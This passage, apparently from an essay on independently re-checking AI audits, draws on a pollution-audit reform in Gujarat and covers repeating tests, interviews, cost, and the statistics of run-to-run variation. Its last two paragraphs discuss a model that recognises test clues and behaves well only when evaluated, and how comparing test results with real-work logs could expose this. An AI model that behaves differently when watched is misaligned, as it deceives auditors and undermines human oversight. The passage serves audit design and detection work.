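| Interviews | Interview a random sample of the same employees | Whether people changed their answers or were afraid to talk |
| Judgement about safety culture | Give a second opinion | Which opinion is right |
| Tests of a model that has since changed | Nothing, unless the developer kept the old version | The original result |

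Tests of a fixed model are most like the pollution readings in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues warn that changes to an AI system can make parts of an audit's conclusion misleading within days or weeks, so the developer should save a complete copy of the system, including its filters and tools, on the day of the original test.

Repeating a log analysis can show whether the auditor counted correctly. But if both teams use logs that the developer selected, the second team hasn't independently checked the system, just as an engineer who only rereads the auditor's notebook hasn't checked the factory. To do a back-check, the second team would have to take a fresh sample directly from the developer's systems.

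Interviews are harder to repeat because the first conversation can affect the second. By the second interview, an employee may have remembered more, come to regret being frank, or discussed the interview with colleagues. The second interviewer can at least ask the employee whether the auditor's notes are accurate, which would expose invented or distorted statements.

If a second auditor reviews a judgement such as "this company takes safety seriously", the result is only another opinion, because the judgement isn't a measurement. But a second team can recheck some of the facts behind it. If the first auditor reports that managers answered safety concerns within five days on average, the team can draw 30 concerns from the company's records and check the dates.

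### Obstacles to repeating AI tests

The second team needs access, which the developer can refuse unless the first auditor's contract or a law provides for back-checks. The two teams should also not depend on each other for work or references. Government institutes could check private auditors, much as the engineering colleges in Gujarat checked auditors they didn't compete with.

Cost is a smaller obstacle if the second team repeats only a sample. METR used about $400,000 worth of model credits to investigate the attack on Hugging Face, so repeating a random tenth of the AI analysis might have cost around $40,000. Staff time would add to that, because a new team first has to learn the developer's systems. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues put the cost of the whole reform at $1,300 per factory and the benefits of lower pollution at $7,300, though they call these numbers far from definitive.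 Nobody can yet make a similar calculation for AI audits, because it would require an estimate of the harm they prevent.

A language model can give different answers to the same question, so two honest teams will rarely get identical results. Suppose the auditor runs a hacking task 50 times and the model succeeds twice, while the second team runs it 50 times and sees six successes. If the model's true success rate is 8%, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in five. With 500 runs each, the same rates (20 successes against 60) would almost certainly mean that the teams had tested different systems, used different methods or reported their results differently. The organisers should therefore decide before the back-check how many runs to make and how large a gap they will investigate.

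A model that notices it is being tested is a more serious problem, because it may behave well for both teams. Their results would match and the auditor would deserve credit for accurate work, yet the model could still be dangerous in ordinary use. Factories that switched on their filters for the auditor could fool only visitors they expected, so the engineers came unannounced. But a model may recognise a test from clues in the task itself, such as an invented company or a password left in an obvious place, and those clues remain when another team repeats the test.

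The second team could change such details and compare the results with logs of the model's real work. For example, if the logs show that the model misuses a password in one real task out of 1,000, finding no misuse in 1,000 test tasks means little, since that would happen by chance 37% of the time. Finding none in 10,000 test tasks would happen by chance only about once in 22,000 tries, so it would suggest that the model behaves differently in tests or that the test tasks are too unlike its real work.
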